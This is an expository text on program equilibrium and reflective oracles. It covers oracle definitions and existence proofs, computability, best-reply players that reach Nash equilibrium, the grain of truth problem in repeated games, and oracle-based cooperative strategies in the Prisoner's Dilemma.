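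The stable populations also do not establish a program equilibrium, which requires that no other program would do better. The simulation compared only three prompts, using the average scores of the programs they produced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore call the results approximate equilibria. They also note that writing about such strategies in the model's training data may have influenced its programs. If a model writes tit for tat, its training data probably described that strategy, so these experiments do not show that players would discover cooperation without prior exposure to the theory.

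Lin and colleagues had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program as a best reply to the other's. The procedure quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games, but gave unstable results in a game where two players gather food together. In the coordination games, both players prefer the same outcome, so neither has a reason to defect. Only the language model sees the opponent's code, and it does so before the match, so the programs do not read each other during play. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect, so the same procedure would lead to mutual defection unless the model began writing programs that respond to the opponent's code.

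## Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues give every program an oracle that answers questions about what programs do. Programs can then predict each other directly, without the endless mutual simulation that would occur on an ordinary computer.

### Why a halting oracle is not enough

A player with a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program halts, can predict such programs safely. The player first asks the oracle whether the opponent's program halts, and runs it only if the answer is yes.

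This method fails when the opponent has a halting oracle too. Suppose some procedure that uses the halting oracle could determine whether any other program that uses the halting oracle halts. The forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* gives a short proof that no such procedure exists. With it, one could write this program:

```
T:
    use the procedure to find out whether T halts
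    if it does:
        run forever
    else:
        halt
```

T needs only the halting oracle, so the procedure should predict it correctly. But T does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts.

A stronger oracle could answer questions about programs that use the halting oracle, but the same argument shows that programs using the stronger oracle could not predict each other. Adding still stronger oracles produces a hierarchy. A player at a higher level can predict a player at a lower one, much as Howard's programs with long simulations can predict those with short ones, but two players at the same level still cannot predict each other.

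*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same ladder for programs that learn to predict sequences of bits. Programs with access to any given deterministic oracle can describe a certain class of sources, but no program with the same oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for that class. A stronger oracle makes those forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of sources, and no program with the stronger oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the larger class.

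### Questions about machines that use the same oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the ladder by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Their players are oracle machines, which are programs that can also query the oracle O and flip coins with any rational probability of landing heads.

A query is a pair (M, p), where M is an oracle machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The query means, roughly, "Does M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. M takes no input, so its text must include anything it needs, such as an opponent's text. For example, player 1 can predict player 2 by querying the oracle about the machine that runs player 2's program on player 1's text and returns 1 if the result is C.

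Suppose for now that M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if every such query meets two conditions:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. For example, if a machine ignores the oracle and returns 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 at p = 0.29 and 0 at p = 0.31, but may give either answer at p = 0.3.

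Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. A machine that makes a borderline query twice may therefore get two different answers, and two machines that make the same borderline query cannot coordinate on the result. Independence also means that the probabilities P(O(M, p) = 1), one for each query, describe the oracle completely.

These conditions are circular because M may query the oracle. The oracle's answers determine how M behaves, which in turn determines which answers are correct. It is not obvious that any oracle satisfies the conditions for all machines at once.

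The oracle's freedom at exactly p also limits what machines can find out. A machine can estimate P(M = 1) to any precision by querying the oracle with different values of p, but it can never confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2. A test for exact equality would bring back the paradoxes, because a machine could then return 0 if its own probability of returning 1 is exactly 1/2, and otherwise flip a fair coin. If the probability is 1/2, the machine always returns 0, so the probability is 0. If it is anything else, the machine flips the coin, so the probability is 1/2.

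### Three machines that ask about themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the definition with a version of the liar paradox. The machine M asks whether it is more likely to return 1 or 0, and then returns the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, and x would be 1. If x were above 1/2, M would return 1 less than half the time, and x would have to be 0. That leaves only x = 1/2, where M returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip.

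Changing the threshold changes the coin. Let

M = 1 − O(M, 0.3).

M again returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If this were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would never return 1. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always return 1. So 1 − x must equal 0.3, which gives x = 0.7. The oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7, although M returns 1 with probability only 0.3. When the oracle randomizes, its probability of answering 1 is whatever brings the machine exactly to the threshold, not a measure of confidence.

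The oracle's answer is random only when the query is at the threshold. For the same machine, it always answers yes at p = 0.2 and no at p = 0.4, so another machine can still predict the liar's probabilities without error.

The opposite kind of machine does whatever the oracle predicts:

M = O(M, 0.5).

Let x be the probability that M returns 1. Three values of x are consistent. If x = 1, yes is the correct answer, and if x = 0, no is correct. If x = 1/2, the query is borderline, so the oracle may answer with a fair coin flip. No other value is consistent, because the oracle must answer yes when x is above 1/2, which makes x equal 1, and no when x is below 1/2, which makes x equal 0.

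Each of the three values occurs in some reflective oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if a group of machines query the oracle only about one another, any consistent set of answers about them is part of some reflective oracle. So there are many reflective oracles, and the definition does not favour any of them.

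One oracle may even give different answers about copies of the self-confirming machine. Adding a comment to the machine's text makes a new machine with the same rule, which queries the oracle about its own changed text. The oracle could answer 1 about the original and 0 about the copy, and both answers would be correct. What a machine does therefore depends on the oracle as well as on the machine's rule.

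### Machines that may never halt

A program submitted to a game may run forever, so a useful oracle must also say something about machines that sometimes fail to return anything. Fallenstein and colleagues keep the first condition and change the second:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

For a machine that always returns 0 or 1, P(M = 0) is 1 − P(M = 1), and the conditions are the same as before.

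Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise loops. The first condition forces the answer yes when p is below 0.2. The second forces the answer no when 1 − p is below 0.3, that is, when p is above 0.7. Neither condition applies when p is from 0.2 to 0.7. The width of this range is 0.5, the probability that the machine loops.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows the oracle to give any answer within the range. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which the original existence proof also covers. Each machine must have a single cutoff q such that the oracle answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above q. The oracle may answer at random only when p equals q.

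In the example, the cutoff can be any number from 0.2 to 0.7. If it is 0.45, the oracle answers as if the machine always halted and returned 1 with probability 0.45. The oracle in effect splits the probability of looping evenly between the outputs 0 and 1. A cutoff of 0.2 would assign all of it to 0, and a cutoff of 0.7 would assign all of it to 1.

The oracle may assign different cutoffs to machines with the same behaviour. For example, two programs that only loop could have cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle's answers do not show whether a machine halts, because they can be the same for a machine that always halts and returns 1 with probability 0.45 and a machine that loops half the time.

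A machine can find another machine's cutoff by repeatedly halving an interval. If the cutoff is 0.45, the query at 1/2 returns no and the queries at 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 return yes, so the cutoff must lie between 0.4375 and 0.5. Ten queries would leave an interval less than 0.001 wide. If a query hits the cutoff exactly, the answer is random, but the search converges to the cutoff whichever answer it gets.

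A machine can also imitate the other machine exactly without learning the exact value of its cutoff, q. The imitator picks a random number u between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and after each digit makes one more query in the search for q. It stops as soon as u and q fall in different halves of the current interval, and returns 1 if u is smaller, so it returns 1 with probability q. Each round separates the two numbers with probability 1/2, so the imitator needs two queries on average.

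For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues give each output its own cutoff and require the cutoffs to add up to 1. The cutoffs therefore form a probability distribution over outputs, even for a machine that never produces an output.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all machines at once. They describe a candidate oracle with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

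- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p).
- eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1, including any looping share that the oracle assigns to 1.

A machine's text here includes the contents of its memory, so a machine that has taken one step of its computation counts as a new machine with its own value of eval.

Most pairs of lists are inconsistent. The proof defines a rule that takes any pair of lists and returns a set of corrected pairs. The rule for query is

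- query′(M, p) = 1 if eval(M) > p,
- query′(M, p) = 0 if eval(M) < p,
- query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The rule for eval depends on what M does in its next step:

- If M halts and returns 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that number.
- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
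- If M makes a query, the same formula applies, with the listed probability of the answer 1 in place of r.

A fixed point is a pair of lists that belongs to its own set of corrections. The numbers in its query list define a reflective oracle. To see why, compare eval(M) with what M does within a given number of steps. The probability that M has returned 1 by then is at most eval(M), and the probability that it has returned 0 is at most 1 − eval(M). Both statements are trivial for zero steps, and the rules for eval extend them by one step at a time. In the limit,

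P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

The value eval(M) is at least P(M = 1) and at most 1 − P(M = 0). If P(M = 1) is above p, then eval(M) is also above p, so query returns 1. If P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, so query returns 0. These are the two conditions a reflective oracle must satisfy. When M always halts, the two bounds are equal, and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. When M may loop, eval(M) can lie anywhere between the bounds, and query's answer changes from 1 to 0 as p rises past it.

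The last step is to show that a fixed point exists. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if the space of candidates is compact and convex, each candidate's set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex, and the rule has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of candidates and a corresponding sequence of corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction to the limit of the candidates. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. Here every query and every machine adds a dimension, so the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension to infinitely many dimensions.

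The oracle needs random answers to meet these requirements, as the liar M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) shows. If the oracle could answer only yes or only no, the candidates for x would be 0 and 1. The correction to 0 is 1 and the correction to 1 is 0, so neither is a fixed point. Allowing every probability between them makes the space convex, but that alone does not guarantee a fixed point. The correction to x is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. If the rule allowed only one of these values at x = 1/2, its graph would jump across the line on which x equals its own correction without meeting it. Permitting every value from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 adds a vertical segment that crosses the line there, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

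Fallenstein and colleagues thus need randomness only where the oracle's answer would otherwise have to switch abruptly between yes and no. Their argument resembles the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the connection becomes exact when the machines are players.

### How computable the oracle is

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, and an ordinary program cannot compute one. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Then a version of the liar could use that program instead of querying the oracle. It would calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked about this liar at threshold 0.5, then return 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This liar flips no coins and makes no queries, so it always returns the same output, and a reflective oracle must predict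 that output with certainty. The true probability is therefore exactly 0 or 1, and a calculation accurate to within 1/3 is enough to tell which. The liar then returns the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning a program can print a series of guesses for each answer probability that converges to the right value. The output doesn't show how close the current guess is.

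Their program lists all possible queries in some order and builds the oracle in levels:

1. At level k, it assigns each of the first k queries a multiple of 1/2^k as the probability of the answer 1.
2. It runs the machines in these queries for at most k steps, using the assigned probabilities for their oracle calls. It cuts off any run that takes longer or that makes a query further down the list. It also shaves a little off the probability of each answer, to allow for rounding.
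3. If the outputs it has seen already contradict one of the assigned answers, it rejects the assignment.
4. Otherwise it moves to level k + 1, adds the next query and refines the earlier values, each by at most 1/2^(k+1). If no refinement passes the test, it goes back and tries another assignment at the previous level.

The program might at first assign a probability of 1 to the answer "yes" for the liar's query at 0.5, because the liar does not finish within the few steps it gets. At a later level the liar finishes and nearly always returns 0, which contradicts that answer. The allowed refinements are too small to lower the probability to 1/2, so the program has to backtrack.

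The search can't fail at every branch, because a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives an acceptable assignment at every level. Each level has only finitely many assignments, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and the level eventually settles. The settled values converge to a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell from the output whether a level has settled. The number of possible assignments also grows very quickly. At level 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible values, which gives about 10^30 assignments.

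Wyeth and colleagues call the result surprising because nothing in the original construction indicated that the oracle belonged anywhere in the usual hierarchy of uncomputable problems. They extend the result to their stricter definition and to machines with more than two outputs.

A halting oracle is limit-computable too, because one can guess that a program never halts and change the guess if it does. But Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot replace halting oracles, in the sense that no machine can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a machine would also work with a limit-computable reflective oracle. Since a halting oracle is enough to calculate anything limit-computable, the machine could then calculate that reflective oracle's answers. The liar that calculates its own answer would contradict the oracle again.

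Some reflective oracles still contain the solution to the halting problem. Suppose we number all the ordinary programs and make one copy of the self-confirming machine for each. Any pattern of answers about the copies is consistent, so some reflective oracle answers yes about each copy whose program halts and no about the rest. The same method can store any infinite sequence of zeros and ones. There are more such sequences than programs to print guesses, so most of these oracles are not even limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues reach the same conclusion using machines that never halt, for which an oracle's cutoffs can be set freely.

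At the weak end, some reflective oracles are "low", as a commenter on the post about consistent guessing notes. This means that deciding which programs halt is no harder when every program can use the oracle than when none can. A reflective oracle can therefore predict the programs that use it while adding much less computing power than a halting oracle would.

### Queries instead of simulation

A machine that queries the oracle does not need to run its opponent, so two machines that predict each other both halt. An oracle machine can match its opponent's probabilities exactly with two queries on average, and unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, it never has to cooperate without checking. This also works with more than two players, because the machine can query the oracle about each opponent in turn.

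A player can also query the oracle to learn the opponent's probability of cooperating, whereas one simulation gives only a single action. Neither method lets the player predict the opponent's coin flips in the actual game.

Kusum's predictors show how much the oracle adds. Among the sources of bits that machines with a given reflective oracle can describe, one is a best predictor for the whole class. The probability it assigns to any sequence is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that another source in the class assigns, and this fraction depends only on the other source. Because the predictor belongs to the class, other machines can use its forecasts without leaving the class, which was impossible on the ladder of deterministic oracles.

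However, nobody can run these machines. A player can approximate a limit-computable oracle, but if it stops the approximation after a fixed time, it may get a wrong answer without warning.

The players must also share one oracle, because a reflective oracle answers correctly only about machines that use it. If player 1's oracle answers yes about the self-confirming machine and player 2's answers no, player 1 will wrongly predict what that machine does when it uses player 2's oracle. The problem remains when the oracle is approximated, since two searches that try assignments in different orders may settle on different oracles. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

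The oracle's definition also doesn't determine which of several consistent outcomes occurs. For the ε-grounded FairBot, the action it takes by default, with probability ε, determines the outcome. The self-confirming machine O(M, 0.5) has no such default, so its output depends on which reflective oracle is used.

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* sketches an oracle that a computer could run, because it has to be right only about machines that finish within a time limit. A machine the oracle is asked about may itself query the oracle about another machine, and so on. The post requires every later machine in this chain to stay within the first machine's limit, so that only finitely many queries matter. The obvious approach of setting a separate limit for each query would not work. Suppose each query included a number n, and the oracle had to be right about machines that finish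 within a time limit polynomial in n. Since a machine can write down a very large number quickly, it could simulate a long computation for n steps and, if the computation had not finished, ask the oracle about the same machine with 2^n in place of n. Starting from n = 10, the number would be 1,024 after one query and about 10^308 after two, so the oracle would have to be right about computations of any length. One reader did not find the existence proof rigorous, but expected it to work.

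Even this limited oracle would be powerful. Suppose any solution to a puzzle is n bits long and easy to check. A machine that guesses n bits at random succeeds with probability at least 1/2^n if a solution exists and 0 otherwise. A single query about this machine, with p set to half of 1/2^n, therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast program for answering such queries would give us a fast general method for solving puzzles of this kind, and nobody knows of one.

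## Players that use an oracle to choose their best reply

A player with a reflective oracle can predict any opponent that uses the same oracle, but it still has to choose an action. Fallenstein and colleagues built a player that takes the action with the highest expected payoff given its predictions. They proved that a group of such players always plays a Nash equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

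### Choosing with one query

Suppose a player can choose action 0 or action 1, and all payoffs are rational numbers between 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the player's expected payoffs from actions 0 and 1, given how everyone else behaves.

The obvious method is to estimate both numbers and take the action with the higher one. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this fails when the actions are equally good. The player can never confirm an exact tie, so it might keep refining its estimates forever. The best-reply player instead puts a single query to the oracle about a machine E:

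```
E:
    run the game with my action set to 1, and call my payoff v1
    run the game with my action set to 0, and call my payoff v0
    return 1 with probability (v1 − v0 + 1)/2, and 0 otherwise

best-reply player:
    play O(E, 1/2)
```

The payoffs v1 and v0 may vary from run to run. On average,

P(E = 1) = (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

If u(1) is larger than u(0), this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1. If u(1) is smaller, the probability is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then both actions are best replies. The player therefore always chooses a best reply.

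To run the game, E has to run the other players' programs. A best-reply player's program consists of one query, so it always halts and the endless simulation does not recur. A player with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare the better of those with action 2, and so on.

### Where causal decision theory enters

E changes the player's own action and leaves the other players' programs as they are. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice in the same way, by the effects it would bring about. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a robot in a simulated world. The robot considers what would happen if the output signal of its decision-making component were replaced with 0 or with 1, while everything else in the world stayed the same.

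The opponent's program may read the player's text, but E does not change that text. So E treats the opponent's probability of cooperating as fixed, even if the opponent is an exact copy of the player. Evidential decision theory would count the player's choice as evidence about what the copy will do. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use this theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to design players that can cooperate with their copies.

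### Equivalence with Nash equilibrium

Suppose n best-reply players play a game. Player i queries the oracle about its own machine E_i, which runs the other players' programs. Let s_i be the probability that player i plays 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies s_1, …, s_n form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions on the n queries (E_i, 1/2).

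A mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected payoff. For player i, this means s_i must be 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and can be any probability if they are equally good. The oracle's answer to (E_i, 1/2) must meet the same conditions. Any randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle's answers to borderline queries, since the players do not flip coins to choose their actions.

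Every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises in this way. Given any equilibrium, we can set the oracle's answers to the n queries to the equilibrium's probabilities. These answers meet the reflective conditions, and the machines E_i query the oracle only about one another, so some reflective oracle gives these answers. With that oracle, the players play the chosen equilibrium.

### Matching Pennies

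Deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly have no consistent outcome in Matching Pennies, but best-reply players do. Let heads be action 1, and let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Player 1 wins if the choices match, so heads is worth y and tails is worth 1 − y. E_1 therefore returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. Player 2 wins if the choices differ, so by the same calculation E_2 returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

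If y were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to player 1's query, so x would be 1. E_2 would then never return 1, so player 2 would always choose tails and y would be 0, which is a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is 1/2. Player 2 randomises only if the probability that E_2 returns 1 is 1/2, so x is 1/2 as well.

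Every reflective oracle must therefore make both players choose heads half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to a condition that the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action meets this condition if it still looks best once the player takes into account what choosing it reveals. For player 1, flipping a fair coin meets the condition, but choosing heads does not, because a player 2 who predicts heads will choose tails.

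### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Let C be action 1 and D be action 0, and divide the payoffs by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, then

u(1) = 3q/4 and u(0) = (3q + 1)/4.

Defecting is better by 1/4 whatever q is, so

P(E = 1) = (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8.

This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle must answer 0. The best-reply player therefore defects against every opponent, including a copy of itself, so two best-reply players get 1 each in the original payoffs.

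Players can therefore predict each other perfectly and still not cooperate. These players have no proof limits and never get stuck simulating each other, yet they do no better than two DefectBots. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot can sustain cooperation because their cooperation depends on the opponent's. The best-reply player defects whatever it predicts, so its opponent gains nothing by cooperating.

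In the program game, the best-reply player is often a poor program to submit. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, it gets an average payoff of 1.3, the same as DefectBot, while CooperateBot would get 3. The best-reply player takes the best action given how the opponent behaves towards its program, but a different program could lead the opponent to act more favourably.

### Building games from oracle queries

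Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn a finite list of queries into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. The machines in these queries may only make queries that are on the list, and each may make at most a fixed number B of them.

For a list of n queries (M_i, p_i), the game has three kinds of players, who each choose 0 or 1:

- There is one main player for each query. The probability that main player i plays 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. The player gets p_i for playing 0 and an average of P(M_i = 1) for playing 1, so their best reply is the answer that a reflective oracle must give.
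- Each main player has B copying players, whose actions stand for the oracle's answers when a machine makes that query. Several are necessary because a machine that repeats a query needs independent answers.
- Each copying player has an auxiliary player, who makes sure that the copying player uses the same probability as the main player.

The total is n + nB + nB = n(2B + 1) players.

The copying player gets 1 for matching the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 for matching the main player when the copying player does not. Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability q and the copying player plays 1 with probability r. The auxiliary player then expects r(1 − q) from playing 0 and q(1 − r) from playing 1. If r were larger than q, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copying player would then also play 0, so r would be 0 and could not be larger than q. By the same argument,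 r cannot be smaller than q.

For the liar M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, they get 1 if the copying player plays 0 and nothing otherwise. If both play 1 with probability x, playing 1 is worth 1 − x on average. The only equilibrium is x = 1/2, the fair coin flip that every reflective oracle must use for this query.

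Such lists have consistent answers because, by Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium. Any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds these answers.

### Games that continue over time

Leike and colleagues extend the best-reply player to games that go on forever, in which later payoffs count for less. After each history of play, the player calculates each action's value by looking far enough ahead that the remaining payoffs hardly matter. It then chooses an action with the same kind of oracle query as before.

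If the players have each other's programs, they play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means their strategies are best replies after every history, including those that never occur in play. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so every computable game has a limit-computable equilibrium of this kind.

### The grain of truth problem

Players who do not have each other's programs must learn from how the others play. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study this kind of learning in games that repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies, plays a best reply to those beliefs and updates them after each round. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use, the players eventually predict future play accurately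 and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This condition is hard to satisfy for every player at once, because the set of strategies the players have beliefs about must also contain their best replies to those beliefs.

Kalai and Lehrer give an example of a set that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until round t, where t may be infinite, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies will cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect, then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the set. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

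Leike and colleagues note that adding tit for tat breaks this property, because a player's best reply may then fall outside the set. Similarly, if the set contains every computable strategy, best replies to beliefs over that set are generally not computable.

A reflective oracle removes this obstacle. The strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute include every computable strategy. One machine with the same oracle can combine all these strategies into a mixture that gives each a positive weight. Another can use a query like (E, 1/2) to compute a best reply to opponents who play according to the mixture. This best reply is then one of the strategies in the mixture, so players who use the mixture as their initial beliefs about each other have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues presented this solution in a 2016 paper, and Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General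 Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains proofs that the paper leaves out.

### Convergence in a known repeated game

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their theorem about repeated games has these conditions:

- The same computable game repeats forever.
- Players know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions.
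- Each player's beliefs about each opponent are given by the mixture, independently of their beliefs about the others.
- Each player plays a best reply to these beliefs, computed with the shared oracle.

Then, for any ε above 0, with probability 1, play from some round on closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. Only the probabilities of what happens during play need to be close to those of the equilibrium, so the players may still be wrong about how the others would respond to actions that nobody takes.

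Leike and colleagues wrote that the players must also know that the others are Bayesian, meaning that they update their beliefs and play best replies to those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues corrected this, saying that the others must be Bayesian but the players don't need to know it.

If the players in repeated Matching Pennies care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, so it never needs to randomise. These players randomise because their two actions become exactly equal in value, which makes the oracle's answers random.

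The oracle-based set of strategies allows such learning despite earlier impossibility results that seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once in games like Matching Pennies, and the oracle-based set violates one of them. Under that condition, for any randomised strategy in the set, some deterministic strategy in the set must always take actions that the randomised strategy also takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle-based set contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the action of the t-th machine on a list of all machines and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on this list, so in at least one round it takes an action that the querying strategy never takes.

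Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions will almost never be exactly equal in value, so rational players will not randomise, and in Matching Pennies they would fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by allowing only computable games, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The oracle can also create exact ties by slightly adjusting the values through the probabilities it assigns to machines that never halt. Convergence in Matching Pennies therefore depends on a fine adjustment that players without such an oracle would have no reason to expect.

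### Convergence in an unknown game

Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing can fail to reach an equilibrium even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in repeated Matching Pennies. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time but could win every time by always choosing heads. Player 2 could also win every time by doing the opposite of player 1.

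Neither player changes strategy, because each starts out nearly certain that any deviation would bring a payoff of 0 forever. Their current payoffs never get low enough to make the risk seem worthwhile, so they never find out that they are wrong, even though both assign some probability to the truth.

Thompson sampling solves this problem by making players explore. A player picks one hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a long stretch as if that hypothesis were true. The player then updates its beliefs and picks again. The hypotheses cover every environment that a machine with the oracle can simulate, so players don't need to know at first that other players exist.

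Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling in a computable game, then for any ε above 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time. Each player's starting probabilities must add up to 1, and the player must be able to compute them to any precision. The game need not repeat and can be one endless sequence of different situations. Some strategies that approach best replies in this way are limit-computable.

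This convergence is weaker than in the known repeated game. The probability of a poor strategy shrinks towards zero, but poor strategies may keep appearing forever. The result also does not give a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because players cannot learn about situations they never encounter.

Exploration can also reduce a player's payoffs. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* points out that Thompson sampling sacrifices payoffs over long periods before it converges, and suggests that gentler exploration might work under some assumptions. The theorem compares the player's strategy with the best one available from the current situation and ignores losses the player has already caused, so a player who has permanently ruined their prospects can still satisfy it.

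### A foundation for game theory?

Fallenstein and colleagues describe their result as a foundation for classical game theory. A classical game starts with a list of players, although players in the real world are physical objects like any others. The best-reply player needs no such list, only a program that simulates its surroundings, which may include opponents. The players reach a Nash equilibrium by each choosing the best action, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) describes as getting there "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)".

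However, the players' predictions agree only because they share an oracle, and the oracle also determines which equilibrium they play. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The game has three Nash equilibria: both choose a, both choose b, or each chooses their preferred action with probability 2/3, which gives each only 2/3 on average. Each equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle, and nothing in the players' reasoning favours one over another. The result therefore explains how players can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not how they would come to share those beliefs.

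The type of equilibrium depends on how the oracle works. Reflective oracles answer separate queries independently, so the players randomise independently, as Nash equilibrium requires. The forum post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a device that draws its answers to all queries from one joint distribution. Each answer must be correct given what it reveals about the others. Best-reply players with this device play a correlated equilibrium, in which their actions may depend on a common random event. In the Battle of the Sexes, the device could make both players choose action a with probability 1/2 and both choose b otherwise, an outcome that no reflective oracle can produce and that gives each player an average payoff of 1.5.

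The learning theorems strengthen the case for a foundation, because the players no longer start with correct predictions of each other. MIRI's announcement of the 2016 result, *New paper*, calls it a "surprising and somewhat satisfying basis" for approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games. But a repeated game usually has many equilibria, and the theorems do not determine which one the players approach. The set of strategies the players consider also depends on their shared oracle. It includes every computable strategy, so it covers opponents without an oracle, but an opponent with a different oracle might use a strategy outside it.

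Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to follow a Nash equilibrium before learning has taken place. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games, the player might well choose paper, although the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose all three moves with equal probability.

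## Cooperation between players that use an oracle

The best-reply player uses its oracle only to find the action with the higher expected payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always D. An oracle machine can instead use its predictions to make its own probability of cooperating depend on the opponent's, as the programs that simulate each other do.

### The matching player

A player can copy its opponent's probability of cooperating by asking the oracle about a random threshold:

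```
matching player:
    u = a random number between 0 and 1
    ask the oracle whether the opponent cooperates
        with probability greater than u
    if the answer is yes:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.7, the answer is yes whenever u is below 0.7, so the matching player cooperates 70% of the time. This takes two queries on average if the player draws u one binary digit at a time. A player designed to do something other than copy can narrow the probability down by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

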